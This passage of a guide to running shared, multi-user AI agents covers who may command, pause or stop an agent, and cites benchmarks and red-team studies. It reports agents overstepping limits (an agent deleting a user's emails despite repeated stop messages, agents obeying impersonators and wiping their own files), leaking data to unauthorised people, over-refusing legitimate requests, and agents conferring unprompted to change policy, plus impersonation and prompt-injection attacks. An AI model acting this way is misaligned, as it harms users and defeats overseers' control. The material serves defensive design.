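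Another bot may be passing on someone else's request. If the agent obeys a build bot because Ana trusts it, anyone who can make that bot post a message can use the bot's rights. The gateway also has to record where such messages came from. GitLab describes a flaw in which OpenClaw stored messages from one agent session to another as ordinary user messages, without recording their origin, so the model could treat them as a person's instructions.

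A code repository might report by webhook that Ben has merged a change. The sender is the program that sent the webhook, and Ben's name is only part of the report. OpenClaw treats the contents of webhooks as untrusted even when they come from the owner's own systems, because an email or document inside them can contain a prompt injection.

By default, Hermes Agent refuses dangerous commands in webhook sessions and scheduled tasks because nobody is there to approve them. But a command that Ben has approved with `/approve always` may still run there.

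Scheduled tasks can keep running after the conversation that created them ends, and even after their creator leaves the organization. The gateway should store the creator's account number with each task, look up that person's role at every run, and suspend the task if they no longer have one. When someone edits a task, the gateway should replace the stored account number with the editor's. Otherwise Chloe could rewrite one of Ben's tasks and have it run with his rights.

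### Removing people who leave

When Dev's contract ends, removing him from the channel stops his messages there but may leave his private access intact. In Hermes Agent, a pairing approval lasts until the owner revokes it, and the gateway checks these approvals before the allowlists. If Dev was paired, deleting his number from an allowlist doesn't end his access, so Ana has to run the separate revoke command. OpenClaw also stores pairing approvals apart from the configuration file, so she has to check both places.

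She should also remove Dev's other accounts and links, reassign or delete his scheduled tasks, and replace any webhook secrets he knew.

On Discord, OpenClaw can do part of this automatically. Ana can define a group as everyone who can currently view a particular channel and admit that group to private chats with the agent. OpenClaw checks membership with Discord each time it authorises a sender, and grants no access through the group if membership can't be confirmed. Removing Dev from the channel therefore ends his private access, unless another entry admits him. However, anyone who can add people to that channel can also let them use the agent.

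## Enforcing the rules in software or leaving them to the model

Once the gateway knows that a message came from Dev, either the gateway or the model has to apply the rules in his column of the table. The gateway can refuse commands and withhold tools that the table doesn't allow him. Alternatively, Ana can write the rules in plain English in the agent's standing instructions and rely on the model to follow them. This takes five minutes and covers rules that no command list can express, such as letting Dev ask only about his own project. But it works only if the model keeps to the rules while several people talk to it, some of whom want it to break them.

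### One role for everybody

Programs send text to a language model as a list of messages, each labelled with a role, usually "system" for the standing instructions, "user" for what the human writes and "assistant" for the model's replies. In *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents*, Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) point out that the interfaces they tested have no separate roles for different people. When four people write in a channel, their messages all go under "user", with the names added as ordinary text, such as "Ana says" before Ana's words.

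Even if the gateway has verified Dev's account number, the model receives only the word "Dev". If Dev types "Ana says" in his message, the model receives two labels that look alike, unless the gateway removes or marks the one he typed.

Training adds to the problem. In instruction tuning, a model learns to give one good answer to one conversation. Developers then typically collect people's preferences between answers and use them to train a reward model, which scores each answer with a single number. Yang and colleagues argue that this number reflects what an average user likes, and so can't represent two people with different wishes or rights. Developers also train models to give system instructions priority over user messages, which helps Ana's written rules prevail over Dev's messages, but her own messages in the channel arrive in the same user role as his.

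The study expresses a shared agent's task as a formula. U measures how well an action serves a person, and w is the weight given to that person. The agent should choose the action with the largest total for all n people:

w₁U₁ + w₂U₂ + … + wₙUₙ

On the April 2026 project page for *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents*, the agent chooses the action with the highest total after each user's gain or loss is multiplied by that user's weight. The revised paper also limits the agent to actions the policy allows. Suppose Ana's weight is 5 and Dev's is 1, and showing Dev the salary file is a gain of 6 to him and a loss of 1 to Ana. The total is (1 × 6) − (5 × 1) = 1, which is more than the 0 for doing nothing, so the sum alone favours showing him the file. If the policy bars Dev from seeing it, the added condition rules this out however much he wants it. Software can enforce that condition, whereas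 a rule in a prompt is just more text that the model reads alongside Dev's arguments.

### Three tests of shared agents

Yang and colleagues built Muses-Bench, a benchmark that uses office situations with invented employees. The study first appeared in April 2026. The revised version covers 26 models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5 and GLM-5.3, but not the flagship models released since.

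The first test gives the model conflicting requests from people of different rank. In one part, the model chooses which requests to accept and is graded by F1 score, which both wrong refusals and wrong acceptances lower. Gemini 3 Pro scored 97.3 out of 100, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 96.9, and GPT-5.2 scored 57.1. In the other part, the model carries out the requests. GPT-5.6 Sol met 94.2% of the requirements when people agreed and 86.8% when they didn't.

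Job titles can also mislead a model. In one variation, the researchers gave the highest authority to the person with the most junior title and told the model to ignore titles. Claude Sonnet 4.5's score fell by 6.7 points, while three other models' scores hardly changed. If Ben is an operator but also the newest employee in Ana's channel, some models may give his instructions less weight than the table requires.

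In the third test, the model has to arrange a meeting. GLM-5.3 did best, succeeding in 80.1% of cases. Llama 3 70B announced agreement on a time that one participant had just ruled out. When the researchers kept the calendars the same but let a single organiser speak for everyone, the success rate rose by 15 to 32 percentage points in the four models they tried. Keeping track of several people was therefore a large part of the difficulty.

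### Guarding a secret for ten rounds

The second test is closest to the salary file in Ana's channel. The model's instructions name a restricted resource, list the people who may have it, and require the model to give those people the full content and refuse everyone else. Another model then plays several people who talk to the model being tested for up to ten rounds.

Yang and colleagues ran 216 scenarios, divided equally among four conditions. In the first, nobody uses a special attack. In the other three, people falsely claim authorisation, pressure the model or use role-play.

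The privacy score is the share of unauthorised people to whom the model leaked nothing. A reply counts as a leak if it contains protected text, such as a password, or a statement that the model is granting access. If three people lack authorisation and one gets the password, the privacy score is 67 out of 100. The utility score is the share of authorised people who received the protected content. An agent that refuses everybody scores 100 for privacy and 0 for utility, so the two scores need to be read together.

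| Model | Developer | Privacy | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | Zhipu AI | 98.1 | 92.9 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | OpenAI | 92.2 | 94.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Anthropic | 91.1 | 84.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Anthropic | 77.3 | 97.5 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Google | 98.6 | 73.9 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 99.9 | 60.4 |
| GPT-5.2 | OpenAI | 100.0 | 61.2 |

GLM-5.3 came closest to both protecting restricted information and giving authorised people what they were entitled to. GPT-5.2 leaked nothing, but nearly four in ten authorised people didn't get what they were entitled to. Claude Sonnet 5 leaked less than Sonnet 4.5 but refused more legitimate requests. Even a score of 98.1 is a weak guarantee for a salary file, because a colleague who fails once can try again.

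Leaks also become more common as a conversation goes on. Claude Sonnet 5's privacy score fell from 99.7 in the first round to 91.1 in the tenth, and a session in a team channel can last much longer. The type of attack and the way names were written beside the messages made relatively little difference.

When the researchers repeated the test with only one person talking to the model at a time, GPT-5.2 leaked protected text to the attacker in 32% of cases. Claude Sonnet 4.5, by contrast, did worse when other people were present, with its privacy score falling three times as far over the conversation as it did one-on-one. A model that passes in a busy channel may therefore fail in a private chat, or the reverse.

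A more careful prompt might not help Ana. In the first test, Yang and colleagues added a register of verified identities and ranks to the prompt, with a procedure for resolving conflicts. Accuracy rose by 7.3 points for Qwen3-30B and fell by 5.8 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The changes for the other two models were within the margin of error.

These scenarios are synthetic, although human raters judged a sample of 30 access-control cases plausible, at 4.06 out of 5 on average. The models in the access-control test also had only information to protect, whereas an agent with tools can do more damage.

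### Two weeks with real users

*Agents of Chaos*, from February 2026, describes an experiment in which twenty researchers spent two weeks talking to six AI agents and trying to make them misbehave. The agents ran on OpenClaw, four using the model Kimi K2.5 and two using Claude Opus 4.6. They had email accounts, access to Discord and unrestricted access to the command line, and they could rewrite their own instruction files. Each agent's instructions named its owner, but it was up to the model to act on that.

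The agents did most of what non-owners asked, including running commands and transferring files. One agent gave a non-owner a list of 124 emails, then the text of nine that were unrelated to that person. Another refused a direct request for a Social Security number but shared the whole email that contained it.

The agents were more likely to refuse a request because it looked suspicious than because a non-owner had made it, and they did not always agree on what looked suspicious. The same non-owner asked two agents using the same Claude model to move a file, and one refused while the other complied. The two agents later discussed the request without anyone telling them to, and the one that had complied adopted the other's stricter policy.

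The agent that mistook a tester for its owner had detected the same trick earlier. In the original channel, it noticed that the tester's display name had changed but the account number had not. The tester then opened a private channel under the false name, where the agent couldn't see the earlier conversation and accepted the tester as its owner. It complied with requests to delete its memory and instruction files and to transfer administrative access. A gateway that checked the account number on every message would have refused the tester's requests in both channels.

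*Agents of Chaos* attributes such failures partly to the agents' lack of a reliable picture of whom they serve and what they owe to everyone else. They tended to satisfy whoever was most urgent, recent or forceful. The paper also argues that a model can't reliably authenticate an instruction, because instructions and data both reach it as text.

The agents did resist some attacks. They recognised malicious instructions hidden in encoded text and in an image, and they rejected more than fourteen variations of a false claim to administrator status. One agent refused to forge the sender of an email. The agent that had leaked the Social Security number refused to alter stored emails, although it was technically able to.

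The researchers were looking for individual examples of failure and didn't estimate how often agents fail. They also tested only two models, both from early 2026, so the results can't show whether later ones do better. But the damage in these cases depended on the agents' tools as well as the model. If the gateway had turned off command-line access for non-owners, the agents could have misjudged the same people and done much less damage.

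### Deciding before the model writes

Fan, Nie and Dai (2026), in *Harness-MU*, take the decision about access away from the model. Their system, published in June 2026, surrounds it with a layer that works in four stages:

1. The Gatekeeper, an ordinary program, looks up each person's authority and permitted data in the declared policy. Nothing people say in the conversation can change the result.
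2. The Mediator plans a response for each person, such as granting a request or refusing it and offering other help. It uses a model, but its instructions tell it to take the Gatekeeper's permissions as given.
3. Workers write the replies in separate model calls. Each one sees only one person's messages, so Dev's words can't influence the reply to Ana.
4. The ComplianceChecker, another ordinary program, searches replies to unauthorised people for protected text. If it finds any, it replaces the reply with a fixed refusal.

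Fan and colleagues compared four models with and without this layer on the access-control test. The scores below are converted to a scale of 100:

| Model | Privacy without layer | Privacy with layer | Utility without layer | Utility with layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 92.6 | 100 | 59.7 | 98.9 |
| Qwen3.6 35B | 100 | 100 | 71.5 | 99.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 94.0 | 100 | 69.7 | 99.1 |
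| GPT-4.1 nano | 99.5 | 100 | 25.7 | 58.9 |

The perfect privacy scores show only that no reply contained a protected string. The ComplianceChecker blocks such replies, and the scoring program counts the same replies as leaks, so a reply that paraphrased the secret could pass both. Fan and colleagues acknowledge that string matching misses disguised leaks and suggest tracking how information moves through the system.

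Before the final check, DeepSeek's replies scored 93.2 for privacy, barely more than without the layer. Some Workers had presumably received protected content while writing to people who weren't allowed to see it. Keeping that content out of the Workers' prompts would be safer than searching their replies for it afterwards.

The gains in utility are stronger evidence for the design, because the final check can only remove information and so can't explain them. Without the layer, the model has to work out whether the person is authorised while other people argue with it, and it often refuses when it shouldn't. The layer gives the model that decision, so it only has to write the reply.

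The layer also helped with conflicting requests. DeepSeek's accuracy rose from 87.0% to 97.4%, and GPT-4.1 nano's from 30.9% to 78.1%. Some of the gain came from letting the model revise its answer after a program identified the requirements it had missed. Those revisions accounted for about 6.5 points of GPT-4.1 nano's 47-point gain.

This approach requires the model to process about five times as much text. With DeepSeek, the average access-control scenario needed about 50 model calls instead of six. It still finished sooner, in 131 seconds instead of 148, because the Workers run in parallel.

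All these results depend on the list of authorised people being correct. Fan and colleagues supply it to the system as fact, so Dev gains nothing by claiming to be authorised. But if the gateway mistook his account for Ana's, the layer would give him the file. The tests also don't include actions with outside effects, such as sending mail. Two of the four models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4.1 nano, date from 2025, and Fan and colleagues don't test the layer with the newest models in Yang and colleagues' table.

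### What software can't judge

Harness-MU's task is easy in one respect, because the benchmark specifies exactly which text is secret and who may have it. Real requests are often less clear. Suppose Dev asks whether the budget has room for another week of his work. The answer is in the budget folder, which he isn't allowed to read, but a simple yes would probably do no harm. If the gateway blocks the folder, Dev gets no useful answer. If it lets the agent read the folder and say only yes or no, Ana is again relying on the model to keep the rest of the folder private.

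Permission to use a tool doesn't settle whether a particular use of it is right. Software can confirm that Chloe may have the agent send mail and can check the recipient against a list, but it can't easily tell that the agent has attached last year's draft of a contract when she meant the final version. The agent that refused to forge an email in *Agents of Chaos* had access to mail, and it was the model that recognised what was wrong with the request.

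Strict filtering can also remove information the agent needs, as Yang and colleagues suggest. They tested a filter that let the model read only the highest-ranking people's requests. Accuracy rose by 15.3 points for GPT-4o mini but fell by 5.2 for Qwen3-30B, although the fall was within the margin of error. In Ana's channel, hiding everything Dev writes would stop him from steering other people's runs, but the agent would also miss his warning that a client's address had changed.

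Too many refusals can weaken the controls. If the agent keeps turning Chloe down, she may ask Ben to make her requests. The agent will then work with Ben's permissions, and the log will show his name.

### Dividing the work

Before passing a request to the model, the gateway should resolve questions that have a definite answer, such as who sent the message, whether that person may use a command, and which tools and data are available for the task. The model can then interpret the request and choose how to carry it out within those limits.

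| Question | Who settles it |
|---|---|
| Which account sent this message? | Software |
| May Dev reset the session? | Software |
| Can the agent open the budget folder for Dev? | Software |
| Is Chloe's remark an instruction? | The model, within the permissions that software has set |
| Which contract does Chloe mean? | The model, which should ask her if it is unsure |
| Should this unusual email go to a client? | The model may refuse, but a person with approval rights has to say yes |

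The model should be able to restrict what the software allows but never extend it. If the model finds Dev's request suspicious, it can refuse even though he has permission. If it mistakes him for Ana, it still has only the tools and data that Dev is allowed to use.

Ana can often turn a rule that depends on meaning into one that software can enforce. The gateway can't reliably determine whether a question is "about Dev's project", but it can limit the agent to the project folder when the agent is working for Dev. If Dev then asks about salaries, the agent can't open the salary file. This works only if the file's contents aren't already in the conversation, because the model can repeat anything there.

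The rules should still appear in the prompt, so the agent can explain a refusal and suggest that Dev ask Ben. The gateway should generate that text from the table it enforces, or the two will eventually differ. To check whether a rule can be left to the model, Ana can assume that the model believes everything Dev tells it. If he could then get the salary file, she needs to block access in the gateway or the document store.

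## Deciding who may stop a running agent

Suppose Ben asks the agent to send a renewal notice to each of the company's 400 customers, and it sends one a minute. Chloe sees that the first few notices quote last year's prices. In Ana's table of ten rights, only Ana and Ben can stop a run that Ben started. Ben is at lunch and Ana is on a flight, so Chloe can only try to phone them while the wrong notices go out.

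Ana could fix this by letting everyone stop any run. Under that rule, Chloe would have stopped the mailing after three or four notices. But Dev could also stop an hour-long analysis because he wanted the agent for something else or was annoyed with Ben. This is why the table's row for stopping another person's run was provisional.

### Five policies

| Policy | Who can stop Ben's mailing | Main weakness |
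|---|---|---|
| Owner only | Ana | Nobody can act while Ana is away |
| Requester and operators | Ben and Ana | Chloe sees the problem but can't act |
| Anyone who may talk to the agent | Ana, Ben, Chloe and Dev | Any of them can disrupt a colleague's work |
| Anyone in the room | The same four, and anyone else in the channel | The right reaches people Ana never chose |
| Anyone may pause, only operators may end or resume | Everyone can pause it, then Ana or Ben decides | A paused run waits until an operator is free |

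An owner-only rule suits an agent with one user, but in a team it prevents Ben from stopping the agent even when the mistake is his own. The table currently follows the second policy, which works well if an operator is always on duty. The requester is a less dependable safeguard, because people hand long jobs to an agent so that they can do something else.

The third and fourth policies differ only if some people can read the channel but not use the agent. Suppose a colleague from finance is in the channel but not on Ana's allowlist. She may be the first to notice the wrong prices. Letting her stop the run gives her no data or tools, so it requires much less trust than letting her make requests. But in a channel that anyone can join, the fourth policy lets strangers stop the run too.

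Under the fifth policy, Chloe can pause the mailing without being sure that something is wrong. If the prices turn out to be correct, Ben continues it from the next customer. The gateway must be able to pause a run and resume it later, which is harder to build than ending it.

### An invented calculation

The numbers below are invented. They compare the owner-only policy with one that lets everyone stop a run, over 1,000 runs of which 10 go wrong.

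| | Owner only | Anyone may stop |
|---|---|---|
| Minutes until someone stops a bad run | 30 | 3 |
| Harm from 10 bad runs, at $50 a minute | $15,000 | $1,500 |
| Needless stops | 5 | 50 |
| Cost of needless stops, at $40 each | $200 | $2,000 |
| Total | $15,200 | $3,500 |

The open policy causes ten times as many needless stops and still costs $11,700 less. In general, it is cheaper when

bad runs × minutes saved × harm per minute > extra needless stops × cost of each

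Here the left side is 10 × 27 × $50 = $13,500 and the right side is 45 × $40 = $1,800. The two policies break even when harm costs about $6.67 a minute. The owner-only policy is cheaper below that rate, for example when the agent only drafts summaries that nobody has read yet.

At $40 per interruption, a hostile member would have to stop 293 more runs to make the open policy the worse choice, and Ana would remove them from the channel long before that. The open policy loses its advantage as interruptions become more expensive. At $300 each, the two policies cost the same even if nobody is hostile, and at $1,000 each, the open policy costs $51,500 while the other costs $20,000. Fewer hostile stops are also needed to make the open policy worse when each interruption costs more. At $150 each, the open policy costs $9,000 and the other costs $15,750, but 50 hostile stops would raise the open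 policy's cost to $16,500.

If a needless pause costs only $10, because an operator soon resumes the run, the fifth policy reduces the total to $2,000. Operators must then handle 60 pauses in 1,000 runs. If they respond so slowly that each needless pause costs as much as a stop, the saving disappears.

The three-minute reaction time is the most doubtful assumption, because it requires someone to be watching. Claude Tag reports progress on longer tasks by editing a checklist, but Anthropic notes that Slack sends no notification when a message is edited. A thread can look inactive while the agent is working, so colleagues may miss a bad run or stop a good one out of impatience. Asking in the thread how the work is going is a less disruptive first step than stopping the run.

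The calculation also assumes that harm builds up minute by minute, as it does in Ben's mailing. If the agent sends one confidential file to the wrong client, the harm is done before anyone can react. Letting more people stop the agent can't prevent that, but requiring approval before it sends the file can.

### The default in OpenClaw and Hermes Agent

OpenClaw doesn't reserve /stop for owners, so without a command list it follows the third policy. Once Ana writes a list, only the people on it can stop a run, regardless of who requested the run.

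If Chloe isn't on the list, OpenClaw ignores her /stop without replying, and she may assume that the mailing has ended. The gateway should tell her that the run is continuing and alert Ana and Ben, because her attempt is a useful warning even if she isn't allowed to stop the run.

Hermes Agent also follows the third policy until the owner names administrators. According to Nous Research, /stop interrupts the agent and kills all running background processes, so a person who only wants to cancel their own question may also end a colleague's background job.

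People who are allowed to stop an agent also need to know how to do it before an emergency, or they will lose time finding out. For example, Slack rejects slash commands inside message threads, so Hermes Agent users have to type !stop there instead.

Hermes Agent also has a /pause command, which Nous Research calls a global emergency stop. It holds new work across the whole gateway but lets runs in progress finish, so it would not have stopped the wrong notices from going to Ben's customers. Ana would need /stop to end the mailing and /pause to keep scheduled tasks from starting more work.

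### Stopping Claude Tag

Claude Tag shows a Stop button beside its working indicator in channel threads, but not in one-to-one chats. Anthropic's instructions for the button don't limit it to the person who made the request. When someone presses it, the agent stops what it is doing, keeps the session and posts a line naming that person. Naming them should discourage spiteful stops, and it lets others see whom to ask about the stop.

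Guests have fewer rights. By default, Claude Tag doesn't answer in a channel that includes a guest, so the whole team would lose access to it in any channel Dev joined. If an administrator chooses the "Channel only" setting instead, guests can ask questions and reply in threads, but Anthropic doesn't let them stop, mute or restart a session. Dev could start a run but would have no button to end it. He could write "stop" in the thread, but the run would end only if the model acted on his message.

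When the agent uses someone's personal connections, only that person can see the button, according to *Claude Tag*, an independent page about the product. This protects their task from interference, but a colleague who notices something wrong can't stop the task.

On the Enterprise plan, a company can restrict the agent to people with certain roles. If someone without one of those roles replies in a running thread, the model can read the reply as context but doesn't act on it as a request. The finance colleague's warning about prices would at least reach the model. Under the earlier rules in Anthropic's *Restrict where Claude Tag operates*, the model saw only that a message had arrived, so it would not have seen her warning.

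Deleting a message usually doesn't stop a running agent. If Chloe deletes a reply that contained a wrong instruction, Claude Tag receives no notice and keeps the version it has already read. If she edits the reply instead, Claude Tag receives the edit only as a note. To correct the instruction, she has to write a new reply.

Deleting the first message in a thread stops the agent's work there and closes the session. Anything the agent has already posted or pushed to a code repository remains, and the team has to start a new thread to continue the task. The person who wrote the first message may not be the one who asked for the work. For example, Ben might post a bug report, and Chloe might ask the agent to investigate it in the thread below. If Ben then deletes his report, he ends Chloe's run.

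Anthropic also lists six ways to quiet or remove the agent, from the mildest to the most complete:

| Measure | Effect | Who can use it |
|---|---|---|
| Ask it to stay quiet in a thread | It stops following the thread unless someone mentions it | People whose requests it accepts |
| Remove it from the channel | It can no longer read or post there | Any member, unless a Slack administrator restricts the command |
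| Switch it off for a channel or workspace | It doesn't respond there even if someone invites it back | An Owner or a Claude Tag administrator |
| Remove the channel's settings | Anthropic deletes the channel's sessions, memory, scheduled tasks and published pages | An administrator |
| Delete a bundle of credentials | The agent loses that access wherever the bundle applied | An Owner, or in most cases a Claude Tag administrator |
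| Uninstall the app | The agent leaves the workspace and Anthropic deletes the workspace's data | An administrator |

A more drastic measure won't necessarily stop a run more effectively. After an administrator removes a channel's settings, the agent may keep answering there with access inherited from the workspace. A running session may also keep a deleted credential for a short time. To stop Ben's mailing, Chloe should press Stop first and leave the other measures to an administrator.

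Some of the milder measures affect the whole team. By default, any member can run `/remove @Claude`. Anthropic also describes how to save a channel-wide instruction that makes the agent respond only to mentions. The instruction applies to everyone's new threads, but the agent keeps receiving replies in threads it has already joined. Members can also disable scheduled tasks, so Chloe could prevent tomorrow's run of a task that Ben created.

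Claude Tag also accepts typed commands, including !mute and !restart. Anthropic warns that a command must be the only text in a message, so if Chloe writes "!restart please", the agent treats it as an ordinary prompt. In a channel shared with another company, that company's employees can use only !help.

### Who can press Slack's button

Slack's *The next wave of Agent messaging experience* (2026) announced a built-in stop button for agents in August. Slack's documentation doesn't specify who may press it in an ordinary channel. According to Slack's *Agent sessions*, the button appears to "the user" while the agent is working, which could mean the requester, everyone in the thread or everyone in the channel. Slack says all users in a channel can see a session's status and change its title, but doesn't mention whether they can stop it.

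The rule for code channels is clearer. Salesforce, Slack's parent company, says in *Agentic coding is now multiplayer* that anyone in the channel can "pause, redirect, or stop the agent". Slack gives instructions for pressing the button only on a desktop computer and doesn't mention any restriction by role. But it says elsewhere that guests can't use agents, so "anyone" may not include Dev. Ana can find out who can stop the agent in her own channel by checking what Chloe and Dev see during a harmless test run.

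Slack shows the stop button only if the agent's developer has set up the app to receive stop requests. Otherwise, people see a loading indicator that they can't click. Slack also ends the working status after an hour unless the app renews it, and the button disappears when the status ends. The button matters most during long jobs, so the developer should have the app renew the status for as long as the work continues.

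Slack's *agent_session_stopped event* shows that the stop request identifies the person who clicked, so the developer can apply a narrower rule than Slack does. But Slack has already cut off any reply streaming into the channel, so if the gateway refuses Chloe's request, the visible text stops while the notices keep going out. A gateway that refuses a click should immediately post the refusal in the channel.

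If no stop control works, members may still be able to remove the agent from the channel. Slack puts this option in the menu on every message the agent posts. The team shouldn't rely on removing the agent to end work already running on the provider's computers.

### What Article 14 requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The people overseeing a system must be able to intervene in its operation or bring it to a halt "in a safe state" with a stop button or similar procedure. These requirements vary with the circumstances, including the system's risks and how autonomous it is.

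The provider is the company that develops a system, or has it developed, and supplies it under its own name. The deployer is the organisation that uses the system. The provider must build the oversight measures into the system or specify measures for the deployer to put in place. Under Article 26, the deployer must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

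Article 14 therefore doesn't give everyone in a channel a right to stop the agent. Any of the five policies could comply with it, as long as the assigned people can intervene whenever the system is in use. An owner-only policy would be hard to defend if the agent kept working while Ana was on a flight.

Ana's agent probably isn't a high-risk system if it summarises contracts and sends renewal notices. That could change if the team used it to rank job applicants, because the Act lists recruitment as a high-risk use. These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but an amending law postponed them. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), they will now apply from 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules, such as medical devices.

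Stopping "in a safe state" also matters for agents the Act doesn't cover. A mailing can safely stop between one customer's message and the next, but stopping a database conversion halfway through may leave the records unusable. For jobs like the conversion, Ana should have the gateway pause the work at the next safe point and alert an operator, no matter who presses the stop button.

### If the permission check fails

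Suppose Chloe presses Stop while the database that stores everyone's roles is down. The gateway knows which account sent the request but can't look up that account's rights. Under the principle of fail-safe defaults, the gateway would refuse the request. Refusing a request to read the salary file is safe because nothing happens, but refusing a stop request lets the agent continue work that someone has just reported as harmful.

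The gateway should therefore accept the stop once it has verified that the request came from the chat service, which usually doesn't require the role database. It can accept a stop from any account in the channel, record who sent it and tell the operators. OpenClaw's Discord groups grant nothing when the gateway can't confirm membership, which is sensible for /reset but wrong for /stop.

An attacker might disable the role database to gain the right to stop runs. They could then interrupt work but not read anything or give the agent instructions. Where interruptions are very expensive, Ana can keep a local copy of the operator list to use during an outage. The copy may be out of date, so a former operator might still be able to stop a run, but that is a smaller risk than having no working control.

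During the outage, the gateway should also hold Ben's run before the next action that needs a permission check. If it can't look up Chloe's rights, it probably can't look up Ben's, and it needs those to decide whether his run may send the next email.

The owner also needs a way to stop the agent that doesn't go through the chat service. In Hermes Agent, the owner can run an equivalent of /pause from the computer's command line. That command doesn't stop current runs, so Ana also needs to know how to shut down the gateway and any programs it has started.

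### Resuming a stopped run

Ana can let people stop a run when they suspect a problem, because a mistaken stop usually wastes only time. But whoever resumes the run should first find out what was wrong, because a mistaken resumption restarts the harm after someone has already tried to prevent it.

In current products, almost anyone can undo a stop. In Claude Tag, a mention in the thread is enough to resume the task. If this applies to guests under the "Channel only" setting, Dev could resume a run he had no right to stop. In OpenClaw, /stop ends the run but doesn't prevent the next one, so anyone who can talk to the agent can ask for the same work again. Slack describes the button in code channels as a way to pause the agent and enter a new prompt, which helps users change direction but doesn't keep the agent stopped.

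Hermes Agent's `/pause` command holds new work until someone sends `/pause off`. Because the same command starts and ends a pause, if Ana lets Chloe use it, Chloe can apparently also lift a pause that Ana ordered. To let everyone pause the agent but only operators resume it, Ana would need separate permissions for pausing and resuming.

To enforce that rule, the gateway has to mark the session as held and store who paused it and why. It can keep accepting messages, because people need to discuss the problem, but it should not pass them to the agent as new requests. Before an operator resumes the run, the gateway should show what the agent has completed and what it was about to do. It should also recheck the requester's permissions, since they may have changed during the pause.

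People who pause their own runs should be able to resume them. If Dev pauses one of Chloe's runs, Chloe shouldn't be able to overrule him on her own, because he may have noticed something she missed. Ben's mailing is harder, because he is both the requester and an operator. If Ana had to agree every time, the run would have to wait until her flight lands. Ben can resume routine work after replying to Chloe's objection in the thread, but a second operator should agree before he resumes payments or mass mailings.

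Someone also has to set a time limit for held runs. If no operator responds within, say, two hours, the gateway should end the run and keep the record of what it completed. The gateway should never resume the run automatically, because a lack of response doesn't mean anyone has checked the prices.

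## Carrying out a stop command

Suppose Ana has decided that Chloe may stop Ben's mailing. When Chloe sends /stop, the gateway must do eight things, and skipping each one causes a different failure.

1. Recognise the message as a stop command. Otherwise the words go to the model as ordinary conversation, and the notices keep going out.
2. Check that Chloe may stop the run. Without this check, anyone who can post in the channel can end anyone's work.
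3. Find the run she means. A gateway that guesses may cut off the answer to Dev's question and leave the mailing alone.
4. Signal the run to end, and refuse any further model or tool calls from it. Without this, the agent finishes its current step and starts the next.
5. Cancel the tool calls already under way, along with any subagents, which are agents that the run started to do part of its work. If the gateway skips this, the channel goes quiet while a script carries on sending mail.
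6. Deal with the messages waiting in the queue. One of them may be Ben's "then do the trade customers", which would start a second mailing as soon as the first one ended.
7. Record who stopped the run, when, and how far it had got. Without a record, Ben comes back from lunch to a half-finished mailing and doesn't know whom to ask or which customer comes next.
8. Confirm the result in the channel. If the gateway posts nothing, Chloe can't tell a successful stop from a failed one.

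The order can vary a little. If Chloe may stop only her own runs, the gateway has to find the run and look up who requested it before it can finish checking her rights.

### Why a stop can't wait its turn

OpenClaw's *Command queue* explains that each session has only one active run at a time. Other messages either join that run or wait for it to end. If /stop waited in the same queue, the gateway would carry it out only after the run it was meant to stop had finished. The queue holds 20 messages by default. When it is full, OpenClaw drops the oldest ones and later gives the model a short summary of them, so in a busy channel the model might see a queued "stop" only as part of that summary.

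This is why OpenClaw handles /stop immediately. Not every product does this with slash commands. In Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, a command sent while the model is responding normally waits until the turn ends, and only some commands, such as /status, run at once. That delay is fine for changing a setting but would make an emergency stop useless.

The command also has to bypass the model, because a message to the model waits for the current tool calls to finish. If the agent has started a script that loops through all 400 customers, the whole loop is one tool call, and a message asking the agent to stop arrives after the last notice has gone out. Even if the message arrives in time, the model has to treat it as an instruction that overrides the task, and it might still finish the current batch first.

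A halt enforced by the gateway doesn't depend on any of this. Once the gateway stops executing the run's tool requests, nothing the model writes has any effect.

Asking the model to stop at least lets the agent close a file or complete a record before it ends. A gateway can combine the two methods by giving the model, say, ten seconds to finish up and then halting it even if it isn't done. If the job does harm every second, the gateway should halt the model immediately.

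### The inbox deletion of February 2026

Summer Yue, director of safety and alignment at Meta Superintelligence, asked her OpenClaw agent to suggest which emails to archive or delete, and to do nothing until she told it to. It started deleting emails anyway. She wrote that she couldn't stop it from her phone and had to run to her Mac mini.

Willison (2026) reproduces her explanation. The routine had worked on a small test inbox, but her real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, in which the software condenses older conversation to fit the limited amount of text a model can read. Compaction removed her instruction to wait, and the deletions began because that instruction was the only safeguard against them. If software had required her approval for each deletion, that requirement would have survived the compaction.

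Her account explains why the agent started, but not why it kept going. In the screenshot that Willison describes, she asked at 6:00 what the agent was doing, then wrote "Do not do that", "Stop don't do anything" and, at 6:03, "STOP OPENCLAW". The agent kept executing commands throughout. One command included the comment "Keep looping until we clear everything old", so a single tool call may have covered many emails.

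PC Gamer's *I had to run to my Mac mini like I was defusing* (2026) quotes a reply on X claiming that the word "stop" would have aborted the work, and points out that the user never sent that word by itself. The article also raises the possibility that the episode isn't real. The evidence that the episode happened is the user's own posts and screenshot.

The project's release notes support the explanation in the reply. For version 2026.2.24, OpenClaw (2026) lists new stop phrases, including "stop openclaw" and, as an exact match, "do not do that". The gateway also began to accept punctuation at the end of a phrase and stop words in other languages. All three of Yue's attempts are on the current list in OpenClaw's *Chat commands, aborting tasks, and stopping a run*, but her version most likely treated them as ordinary text. A copy of the code change hosted outside the project, OpenClaw's *fix(auto-reply):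 expand standalone stop phrases*, also supports this explanation, since it shows that only six words triggered a stop before the change: "stop", "esc", "abort", "wait", "exit" and "interrupt".

It is plausible that OpenClaw lengthened the list because of her, but nobody has documented a connection. The notes give "STOP OPENCLAW!!!" as an example, which is very close to her last message, though they mention neither her nor the incident. The Openclaw Newsletter lists the release and the inbox story in one issue without connecting them.

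### Stop phrases without a sender check

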